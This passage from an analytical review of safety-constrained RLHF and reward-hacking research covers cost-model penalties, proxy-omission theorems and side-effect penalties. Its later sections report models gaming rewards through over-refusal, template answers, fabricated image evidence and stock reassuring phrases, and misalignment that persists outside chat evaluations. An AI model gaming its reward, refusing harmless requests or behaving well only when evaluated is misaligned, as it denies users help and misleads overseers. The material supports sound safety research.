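The difference was smaller on test prompts but did not disappear. The table below also includes a second small model, Llama 3.2-3B, which the researchers first trained to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
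| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost almost seven points below the limit, but the cost model still scored 23% of its replies as unsafe. Average reward rose slightly under RePO for both models and fell under Safe RLHF, so RePO did not improve safety by reducing measured helpfulness.

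Two features of the experiment favour RePO. First, the cost model used for the fourth column also supplied the training signal, so that column misses any harm the model failed to detect during training. Safety rates were much lower when GPT-4 judged the responses, partly because most of the prompts in that test came from other datasets, including sets of malicious and hateful requests. GPT-4 still ranked RePO above Safe RLHF on both models. Second, both methods used a limit of zero, which is far less demanding for an ordinary average than for a rectified one. A Safe RLHF run with a lower limit might have closed part of the gap, but Peng and colleagues did not report one.

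### A confidence bound on the average

A developer can only estimate an average from a sample, and a lucky sample may make a model look safer than it is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a separate test set.
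2. Train the model with a Lagrange multiplier under a deliberately pessimistic limit: average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ d. The factor K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence.
3. Score the model's replies to the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound is at or below d. Otherwise report "No Solution Found", after which the developer may go back to the original model.

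The developer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of releasing a model whose true average cost is above the limit. With δ = 0.1, the method should release such a model at most 10% of the time. Safe RLHF has no equivalent guarantee, since training with its multiplier can end with the limit still violated and nothing in Safe RLHF prevents the model's release.

The guarantee is still about an average. The standard deviation in the batch of 100 replies described above is about 2.7. If those replies were the whole test, the 90% upper bound on the average would be about 0.25 and the model would fail. The model would pass with 4,000 test replies in the same proportions, because the bound would drop to about −0.05. The larger test gives good evidence that the average is below zero, but a tenth of the replies would still be just as unsafe.

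The pessimistic limit in step 2 discourages such a mixture. With K = 0.5, the batch of 100 would count as −0.1 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.25, well above zero. But the standard deviation grows with any variation in cost, including variation among harmless replies, so the limit reduces the number of unsafe replies only indirectly.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This fits the guarantee but is weak confirmation, because a method that failed 9.5% of the time would still get through 30 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Since every model passed, the experiment also didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In another experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers ran each method once at limits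 of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 test prompts for harmlessness, it chose HC-RLHF's 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

All of this depends on an accurate cost model. The proof covers the average score from the learned cost model, and step 3 uses the same model to score the test prompts. If the model scores some kind of dangerous advice as harmless, a larger test set tightens the bound on the average score, but that average still leaves out the harm from that advice. Training can also magnify such errors, since it rewards replies whose harm the cost model underestimates.

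Even the zero point is uncertain in HC-RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on harmfulness rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the boundary in Safe RLHF. As with a reward model, only the differences between its scores are meaningful. An average score below zero, even if established with high confidence, therefore has no fixed relation to what annotators would call safe.

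The guarantee also assumes that the prompts people send after release resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection and that requests rare in training may become common.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025), Pandit and colleagues argue that adjusting the multiplier λ makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average across training steps, whereas the developer needs a single final model that meets it. They instead hold λ constant and use the rectified penalty introduced earlier, λ·max(E[C] − d, 0).

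The best solution to the penalised problem provably exceeds the limit on average harm by at most ε if the penalty coefficient λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. For rewards of up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. The proof assumes that the best model within the limit earns a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, λ must be twice as large for the same argument to hold. The guarantee applies only to the best solution, which training may not find.

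The researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment. When they fixed λ at 30, all the replies they plotted were in the safe region, including replies to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Many of these replies scored poorly for helpfulness, including some that were potentially useful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the instability of a changing multiplier, but the varying λ was also never more than a third as large as the fixed one, so its smaller size could also explain the result.

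Certifiable Safe RLHF also allows safety compensation. Pandit and colleagues note that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every reply would make training brittle by concentrating it on the worst violation. RePO replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, which gives 0.8 for the batch of 100. Certifiable Safe RLHF averages first and then replaces a negative result with zero, so the same batch has no penalty.

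Its cost model scores replies from 0 to 1 and treats those below 0.5 as safe. No reply can earn a large negative score, which restricts how far safe replies can compensate for unsafe ones. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than a fifth of the replies can score above 0.5, since a larger share would push the average over 0.1 even if all the others scored zero. This protection depends on a strict limit. If the limit d were 0.5, a batch with 60 replies at 0.05 and 40 at 0.95 would average 0.41 and pass.

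### Safe replies that the cost model scored as unsafe

The stronger part of Pandit and colleagues' case concerns the cost model. Besides the refusal about government databases described earlier, they cite a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The assistant replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this reply a score of 0.80, where anything above zero counts as unsafe, while the new cost model gave it 0.05. A score of 0.80 corresponds to only about a 69% probability that the reply is worse than a borderline one, but the penalty uses the score itself, so training would still discourage the reply.

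A larger comparison suggests that such errors are common. Pandit and colleagues collected a Safe RLHF model's replies to 1,000 prompts, scored them with both cost models, and asked human experts to check the replies that each model marked as safe. The new cost model marked 786 replies as safe, and the experts agreed on 714 of them. The earlier one marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The experts therefore agreed with about 91% of each model's safe labels, but the earlier model scored as unsafe at least 628 replies that the experts judged safe.

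The difference was similar on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On the Safe RLHF model's replies, the new cost model scored 0.91 out of 1, close to the 0.89 from human judgements, and the earlier model scored 0.07.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. Different prompts may explain part of the gap. Pandit and colleagues built their dataset around jailbreaks and sensitive words, where they expected the earlier model to fail, and trained the new model on 2,500 examples from it. Their decision to train only on safe and unsafe labels also conflicts with an earlier result from Dai and colleagues, who found that harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost than when they used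 their combined cost model. No one has yet compared the two designs with the same data and training method.

In 1,172 direct comparisons, human judges preferred the Certifiable Safe RLHF reply for harmlessness 677 times and the Safe RLHF reply 455 times, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the Certifiable Safe RLHF reply 602 times and the Safe RLHF reply 503 times, with 67 ties. Because Certifiable Safe RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, these results don't show which change helped, and Pandit and colleagues leave that question to future work.

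False alarms also matter for RePO, which Peng and colleagues trained with one of the published Safe RLHF cost models. Under an ordinary average, a harmless reply that wrongly scores 0.80 does little damage because replies with negative scores can offset it. When training counts only positive costs, nothing offsets the error, so every such reply adds to the penalty and pushes λ higher. Closing the loophole in the average this way therefore requires a more accurate cost model.

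## What happens to everything the penalty does not measure

Even an accurate cost model covers only the harms that its developers thought to label. In Safe RLHF, a quality outside the 14 labelled categories could affect the harm score only by accident. Several theoretical models describe how optimisation affects the qualities a score leaves out. In most of them, the omitted qualities get worse because they compete with the measured ones for a limited resource.

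### A proxy that omits an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, but the robot maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. The attributes all draw on a shared resource, so lowering one frees more of it for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

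Their basic theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute and raise the proxy, so optimisation would not have settled. The argument requires that the proxy rises strictly with each measured attribute, that all attributes count towards a shared resource limit, and that optimisation continues until the proxy cannot be improved.

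For example, a developer might care about helpfulness (x), harmlessness (y) and honesty (z) but measure only the first two. None of the three amounts can fall below zero, and their sum cannot exceed 10, perhaps because they compete for space in a reply. True utility is √x + √y + √z, and the proxy is √x + √y. Training starts at (1, 1, 1) and raises x and y until the sum reaches 10, then begins to lower z so that x and y can keep rising.

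| State (x, y, z) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3, 1) | 3.46 | 4.46 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1) | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| (4.75, 4.75, 0.5) | 4.36 | 5.07 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility peaks at (4.5, 4.5, 1). At that point, adding a small amount of budget raises utility by about 0.24 per unit in helpfulness or harmlessness and 0.50 per unit in honesty, so moving budget out of honesty lowers utility. The best possible state divides the budget equally and has a utility of 5.48.

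Replacing the penalty with a strictly enforced limit would not protect honesty. If training had to keep harmlessness at 3 or more and otherwise maximised helpfulness, it would end at (7, 3, 0), with a true utility of 4.38. The state (6, 3, 1) also meets the limit and has a higher true utility of 5.18. Over-refusal, where an assistant declines harmless requests, is an observed loss of this general kind in language models.

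### How large the loss can be

In the example, the assistant still finishes better than it started, rising from 3.00 to 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its floor may not be a mistake. But the outcome depends partly on the starting point, and an assistant that began at (3, 3, 3) would fall from 5.20 to 4.47.

The loss in utility depends even more on how low honesty can fall. If the budget stays at 10 but each attribute contributes −exp(−amount) to utility and honesty can go below zero, the state (1, 1, 1) has a utility of about −1.1. If honesty's floor is −5, full optimisation ends at (7.5, 7.5, −5), with a utility of about −148. If the floor is −10, it ends at (10, 10, −10), with a utility of about −22,000. In either case, the gains in helpfulness and harmlessness together add less than one point.

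The paper's main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation ends at or below that level if the floor is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. This is true exactly when the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state stays feasible and above that utility. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, since extra helpfulness eventually adds too little to make up for the honesty it displaces.

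Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of the four. Whichever two it includes, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

These results assume full optimisation, but developers normally stop training earlier. They also assume that every attribute competes with the others. This is plausible for only some qualities of a chat assistant, since a more accurate answer is often also more helpful.

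### Pay for measured work

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers paid this way to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests measured only basic skills.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and the employer can pay only for measured results. If the worker is indifferent to risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for measured effort is

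pay rate = B₁ − m·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, and m is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. With B₁ = 4, B₂ = 3 and m = 0.5, the employer should pay 2.5, well below the value of the measured work. If the tasks support each other, so that m is −0.5, the rate rises to 5.5. If m is 2, the rate is −2, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

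Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more extreme example, in which a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job that neglects both is worthless. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how they are divided among these tasks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is therefore the best contract, even though a useful measure of performance exists.

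They cite evidence from business that fits the model. Fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit incentive pay. Under the model, this difference arises because an outlet's long-term value is hard to measure, and a manager on commission might neglect it. Other differences between owners and employees could also explain the pattern.

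For training, the model suggests putting less weight on a measured quality if improving it displaces something important. Training has no close equivalent to a fixed wage, because reinforcement learning needs a reward.

### Limited evaluation of AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. They state five axioms, which they intend to be hard for any alignment researcher to deny:

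1. The quality of a task's output has at least two dimensions.
2. Evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The AI system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a system can combine tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

The paper's first proposition uses only the first four. Let wᵢ be the value the developer places on quality i, rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it, and θ the degree to which the evaluation, rather than goals the system has already absorbed from the developer, drives behaviour. The paper assumes that the system acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight θrᵢ + (1 − θ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one had only (1 − θ)wᵢ. According to the proposition, unevaluated qualities never receive more effort than under the developer's best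 plan and normally receive less, and the outcome is worse than under that plan.

Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split gives each quality 5 units, for a total value of 4.47. If the evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1 and θ = 0.5, the system gives the evaluated quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. It then spends 8 units on the evaluated quality and 2 on the other, for a total value of 4.24.

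This result is milder than the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the system still gives the unevaluated quality some weight of its own. Wang and Huang also concede that an unevaluated quality can benefit from effort on a related quality that is evaluated.

The proposition is less general than the paper claims. If the best plan already puts no effort into an unevaluated quality, the system can choose that same plan and lose nothing. More importantly, the proof covers only evaluations that give some quality no weight. A single score that added up all the qualities with the developer's own weights would lead the system to the best plan. This counts against the paper's argument that one overall score is especially harmful because it compresses every quality into a single dimension. A harm score therefore fails in this way if it ignores some harms or weighs them wrongly, not merely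 because it is a single number.

The paper's main prediction uses a "distortion index", which divides the weight the system acts on by the developer's own weight. The paper applies it to sycophancy, arguing that human raters reward pleasing answers too highly, and to unnecessarily long replies, which evaluations tend to favour. Both behaviours were well documented before the paper appeared, so the theory explains them after the fact rather than predicting them. The paper also states that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 receives too little effort, but this isn't always true. In the example above, changing r to 0.8 gives the evaluated quality an index of 0.9, yet it receives 7.6 units when the best plan would give it 5. Ranking qualities by index is more informative than the cut-off at 1, but all unevaluated qualities have the same index, so the ranking can't identify which of them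 is in most danger.

Wang and Huang also predict that an evaluation will cover a smaller share of an AI agent's dimensions of quality as the agent gets more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 48% with 20. They suggest testing this by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They report no experiments and leave this one to future work.

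*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that turns the idea into a calculation a developer can run before training. The library takes a list of qualities and a set of test questions, each tagged with the qualities it covers, and computes how well the set covers each quality. If no question covers honesty, for example, honesty gets the maximum distortion score of 1. That score follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence that training would make a model less honest. The library also can't flag a quality the developer forgot to list.

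### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The models above show what omission can do under particular assumptions about resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop those assumptions and ask whether a proxy can ever be safe to improve. They compare policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A chat assistant's policy is its distribution over replies. Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

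V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

A proxy V₁ and a true reward V₂ are an unhackable pair if no move from policy π to policy π′ improves the proxy while making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives credit only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives equal credit for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. This proxy sometimes gives a better plan the same score as a worse one, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

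This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5. The proxy is then 1.0 and the true value is 1.5. If it raises the attic's probability to 0.6 and lowers the kitchen's to 0.3, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the true value falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, some changes to a policy raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If a developer can adjust these frequencies slightly in every direction, and the two rewards don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward is constant, and so gives every policy the same score, and pairs in which both rewards rank every policy identically, so the proxy is as good as the true reward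 for choosing between policies. The theorem also holds for only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives this theorem as a special case of a more general one. The paper also corrects a more optimistic result by Skalse and colleagues, who concluded that a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This fails for two policies with different true rewards, because any non-constant proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable. The result holds if the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line.

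For the chat assistant, R − λC is a single reward function, so the theorem applies to it whatever the value of λ. If the developer also cares about honesty and neither score measures it, some change in the assistant's behaviour will improve R − λC and make the true result worse. This argument has a gap for real language models, because the theorem requires a set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so training can't adjust the probability of each reply separately. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without this freedom, and a useful unhackable proxy exists for only one of them.

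They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair as hackable even if the two disagree only about behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. They note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers had usually avoided hacking so far, with some care. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem does show that a developer can't make a harm score safe just by choosing which details to leave out.

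### Penalising every side effect

One possible remedy is to penalise all changes that the task doesn't require, so that the developer need not list everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot can keep every unmeasured attribute at its starting value and the proxy matches true utility with those attributes fixed. In the example with a budget of 10, honesty would stay at 1 and training would stop at (4.5, 4.5, 1), with a true utility of 5.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider keeping these attributes fixed difficult in practice, since the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of them.

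Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested side-effect penalties in small grid worlds. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a weighted measure of how much the current state differs from a baseline state. The developer chooses the baseline, and a bad choice can reward the agent for undoing its own good work.

In one grid world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. A natural baseline for the penalty is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The vase breaks in that baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the vase being intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent ends with 35 points if it leaves the vase safe, but with 48 if it incurs only two steps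 of penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this way of undoing the rescue offsetting.

Researchers trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each of several penalties and scored them on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired one. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.98. Most versions of the penalty that used the do-nothing baseline led to offsetting, and several scored 0. Tuning the penalty weight did not solve the problem, since the researchers had already tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever performed best on the true goal. Some versions avoided offsetting because they penalised only irreversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

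Comparing the world with its starting state prevents offsetting but causes a different failure. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal without touching the sushi, but two of the three types of penalty led it to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues had more success with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing just at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, the comparison starts with the vase already safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The method also simulates the later effects of acting and of doing nothing, to catch delayed harm such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. All the penalties with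 this baseline performed well in the vase and sushi worlds.

How the penalty measures deviation also matters. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In an environment where the agent had to move a box, this penalty did not stop it from pushing the box into a corner where no one could get it out. Penalties that counted how many other states had become unreachable did prevent this.

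The stepwise baseline has its own weakness. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator and on worlds small enough to compare all pairs of states, and the researchers describe the exact method as impractical for anything more complex.

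### Updating the proxy

Another remedy is to change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person inspect the world at regular intervals and then replace the robot's proxy, keep it or switch the robot off. This offers no guarantee if the robot can waste resources, because it could destroy a large amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one before the next inspection. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off immediately.

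The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only to raise a measured one. The person should then choose to measure the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on them. Any increase in a proxy built from these attributes is a real improvement, but only near the current state, because sensitivities change as the robot works. The person therefore has to intervene before the robot moves too far from that state.

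The person can also combine updating with holding unmeasured attributes fixed. At each inspection, they pick the most and least sensitive attributes and let the robot trade only between those two. In the example, suppose the developer stops training at (4.5, 4.5, 1). Honesty is the most sensitive attribute there, so the developer measures honesty and helpfulness and holds harmlessness fixed. Training moves to (2.75, 4.5, 2.75), and true utility rises from 5.24 to 5.44. Harmlessness is now the least sensitive attribute, so the next round trades some of it for helpfulness and reaches (3.625, 3.625, 2.75), with a utility of 5.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this procedure leads to the best possible state if utility has diminishing or constant returns and the resource limit is suitably well behaved. In this example, the best possible utility is 5.48.

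Safe RLHF resembles this procedure in one respect, because Dai and colleagues collected new preference data in each of their three rounds. But the theory assumes that the person sees the whole state and knows which attributes currently matter most. A developer who has never thought to check for dishonesty won't know that honesty has become the most urgent thing to measure.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a more limited guarantee. It describes the definition by Skalse and colleagues as particularly strict and applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the updated proxy. Under its assumptions, the updated proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to that pair. The optimal policy therefore can't score higher than the reference policy on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward.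 The two rewards may still conflict on every other policy that training passes through.

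## How models lower a safety penalty without becoming safer

Experiments with language models show that a safety score can improve while the model gets no safer or becomes much less useful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case at OpenAI, where the team's first model trained with human safety data got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. Several other experiments have found related failures, though few show that relying on a single score caused them.

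### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it gets the best possible value from a harm score that measures only harmful content. Over-refusal is therefore an easy way to lower the penalty. In the OpenAI case, the reward model had learned from human rankings of replies with too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests. After Mu and colleagues corrected the data and trained again, the new model still refused about 15% of harmless requests in a human evaluation.

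Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts like those in XSTest. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means to stop a program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses. It needs to be considered together with results on dangerous prompts, because a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero.

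### The Safety VQA experiments

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of reward affects this behaviour. They trained vision-language models on a task they call Safety VQA (visual question answering), in which the model receives an image and a question and should answer benign requests but refuse risky ones. The requests came from public safety benchmarks, and a larger model labelled their risk. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with one of three automatic rewards.

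The simplest reward, R1, scores little more than the decision to answer or refuse:

| Request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

R1 detects refusals by matching stock phrases and adds small adjustments for length and repetition. It does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer to a benign question gets the same score as a right one of the same length.

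R1 also favours refusal when the model is unsure, a bias that Yao and colleagues built in deliberately. The model isn't shown the risk label, so it has to estimate the risk. If it assigns probability p to a request being risky and otherwise treats it as benign, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 points on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing earns more whenever p is above one third. For an ambiguous request, refusing always earns 1.5 points more.

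The second reward, R2, adds points for words that the reply shares with a reference answer. It also changes the points for refusing and answering, so that answering an ambiguous request now earns more than refusing it. R3 is R2 plus points for naming things that appear in the image.

Yao and colleagues checked the results using a much larger vision-language model as a judge. Its verdicts were kept out of Safety VQA training, so they served as a gold score. The judge received the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It counted a reply as reward hacking if, for example, the model refused without good reason, ignored the question or replied with a short template. The table gives the share of such replies on a test set without ambiguous requests.

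| Model size (parameters) | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

These figures combine needless refusals with other failures, so they are an upper bound on the over-refusal rate, which may be much lower. When the data included ambiguous requests, both refusals and reward hacking became more common. For the smallest model under R1, the reward hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

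The judge also compared each model's replies from before and after reinforcement learning, scoring both from 0 to 10. Under R1, the smallest model's training reward kept rising while the judged quality of its replies fell by an average of 0.98 points. The largest model's average fell by 0.64 points, and 54.9% of its replies got worse. Under R2, average quality rose at every model size, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points, but between 26.4% and 41.7% of each model's replies still got worse.

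Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. They note that in several settings, reward hacking was more common among replies whose reward had increased than among all replies. But this comparison doesn't show whether the earlier model had already failed on the same request, so some of the failures may not be new. The fall in average quality under R1 is better evidence that training did harm.

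R2 both added the reference answer and changed the points for refusing, so comparing it with R1 does not isolate the effect of either change. The change in points probably mattered little on requests that are clearly benign or clearly risky. Ignoring the word matching, it raises the probability of risk above which refusing scores higher from 33% to only about 36%. The reference answer therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement on those requests.

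Each of the three rewards also combines everything into a single score. The study shows that a single score works better when it covers the content of an answer as well as the decision to refuse, but it includes no training method that keeps safety and helpfulness separate. Using a single score could have caused the over-refusal in the study, but the bias in R1 is enough to explain it.

### Right answers with invented evidence

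A model can also reach the right decision without a sound basis. Yao and colleagues designed R3 to discourage this by rewarding replies that refer to the image. Before training, a larger model listed the objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 on average. R3 gives points for mentioning listed items and deducts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

This check matches words, so a model can earn the points by naming objects that have nothing to do with its reasoning. At all four model sizes, reward hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points more common under R3 than under R2. The test set had only 320 requests, so the difference is 7 to 11 replies per model. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, although all four go in the same direction.

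The researchers found a clearer case of invented evidence in a separate chart-reading experiment. One model earned a high reward for a correct answer while citing visual details that were not in the chart. In another run, where they rewarded only the format of the reply, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value.

In the chart task, Yao and colleagues also used a vision-language model to check whether the claims in a reply matched the image, which lowered reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence checks help only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the checker or the task made the difference. Although they say they changed only the checker, they tested word matching on safety questions and the model-based checker on charts.

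Yao and colleagues ran a deliberate stress test for template answers. Their reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 point for everything else, regardless of the request. After training, the judge classed between 45.5% and 68% of replies as reward hacking, depending on the algorithm and the size of the model. No developer would choose this reward for a real assistant, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary safety scores produce templates, but it does show that models learn to exploit a bad reward faster under some algorithms than others.

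### Harsh replies and stock phrases

Anthropic noticed a milder form of template behaviour several years earlier. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers replaced human judgements of harmlessness with judgements from a language model. The model read two replies to the same prompt and chose the less harmful one according to a written principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

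Models trained for too long on this reward became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added reassuring phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The paper calls this Goodharting. A likely explanation is that the preference model scored replies with these phrases slightly higher, so adding them could raise the reward on almost any sensitive prompt.

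The researchers tried several repairs. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies and drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of 16. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited the probabilities used as preference labels to between 40% and 60%. These changes seemed to improve the replies, but the paper describes the problem and the repairs only qualitatively. The preference model also scored helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the researchers did not train a comparison model with separate scores. The episode is therefore consistent with the idea that a single score encourages this behaviour, but it does not test that idea.

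The same paper shows that harmlessness ratings depend heavily on how raters are told to judge evasive replies. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two replies, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new tests, it asked them to prefer a reply that engaged with the issue over an equally harmless evasive one. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the older data fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which crowdworkers following the earlier instructions would probably have rated as an improvement.

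### Safe in chat but not in agentic tasks

A model can also learn to behave safely only in the situations that safety training covers. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that safety training with chat-style prompts made a misaligned model behave well in chat-style evaluations, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions instead of just answering a question.

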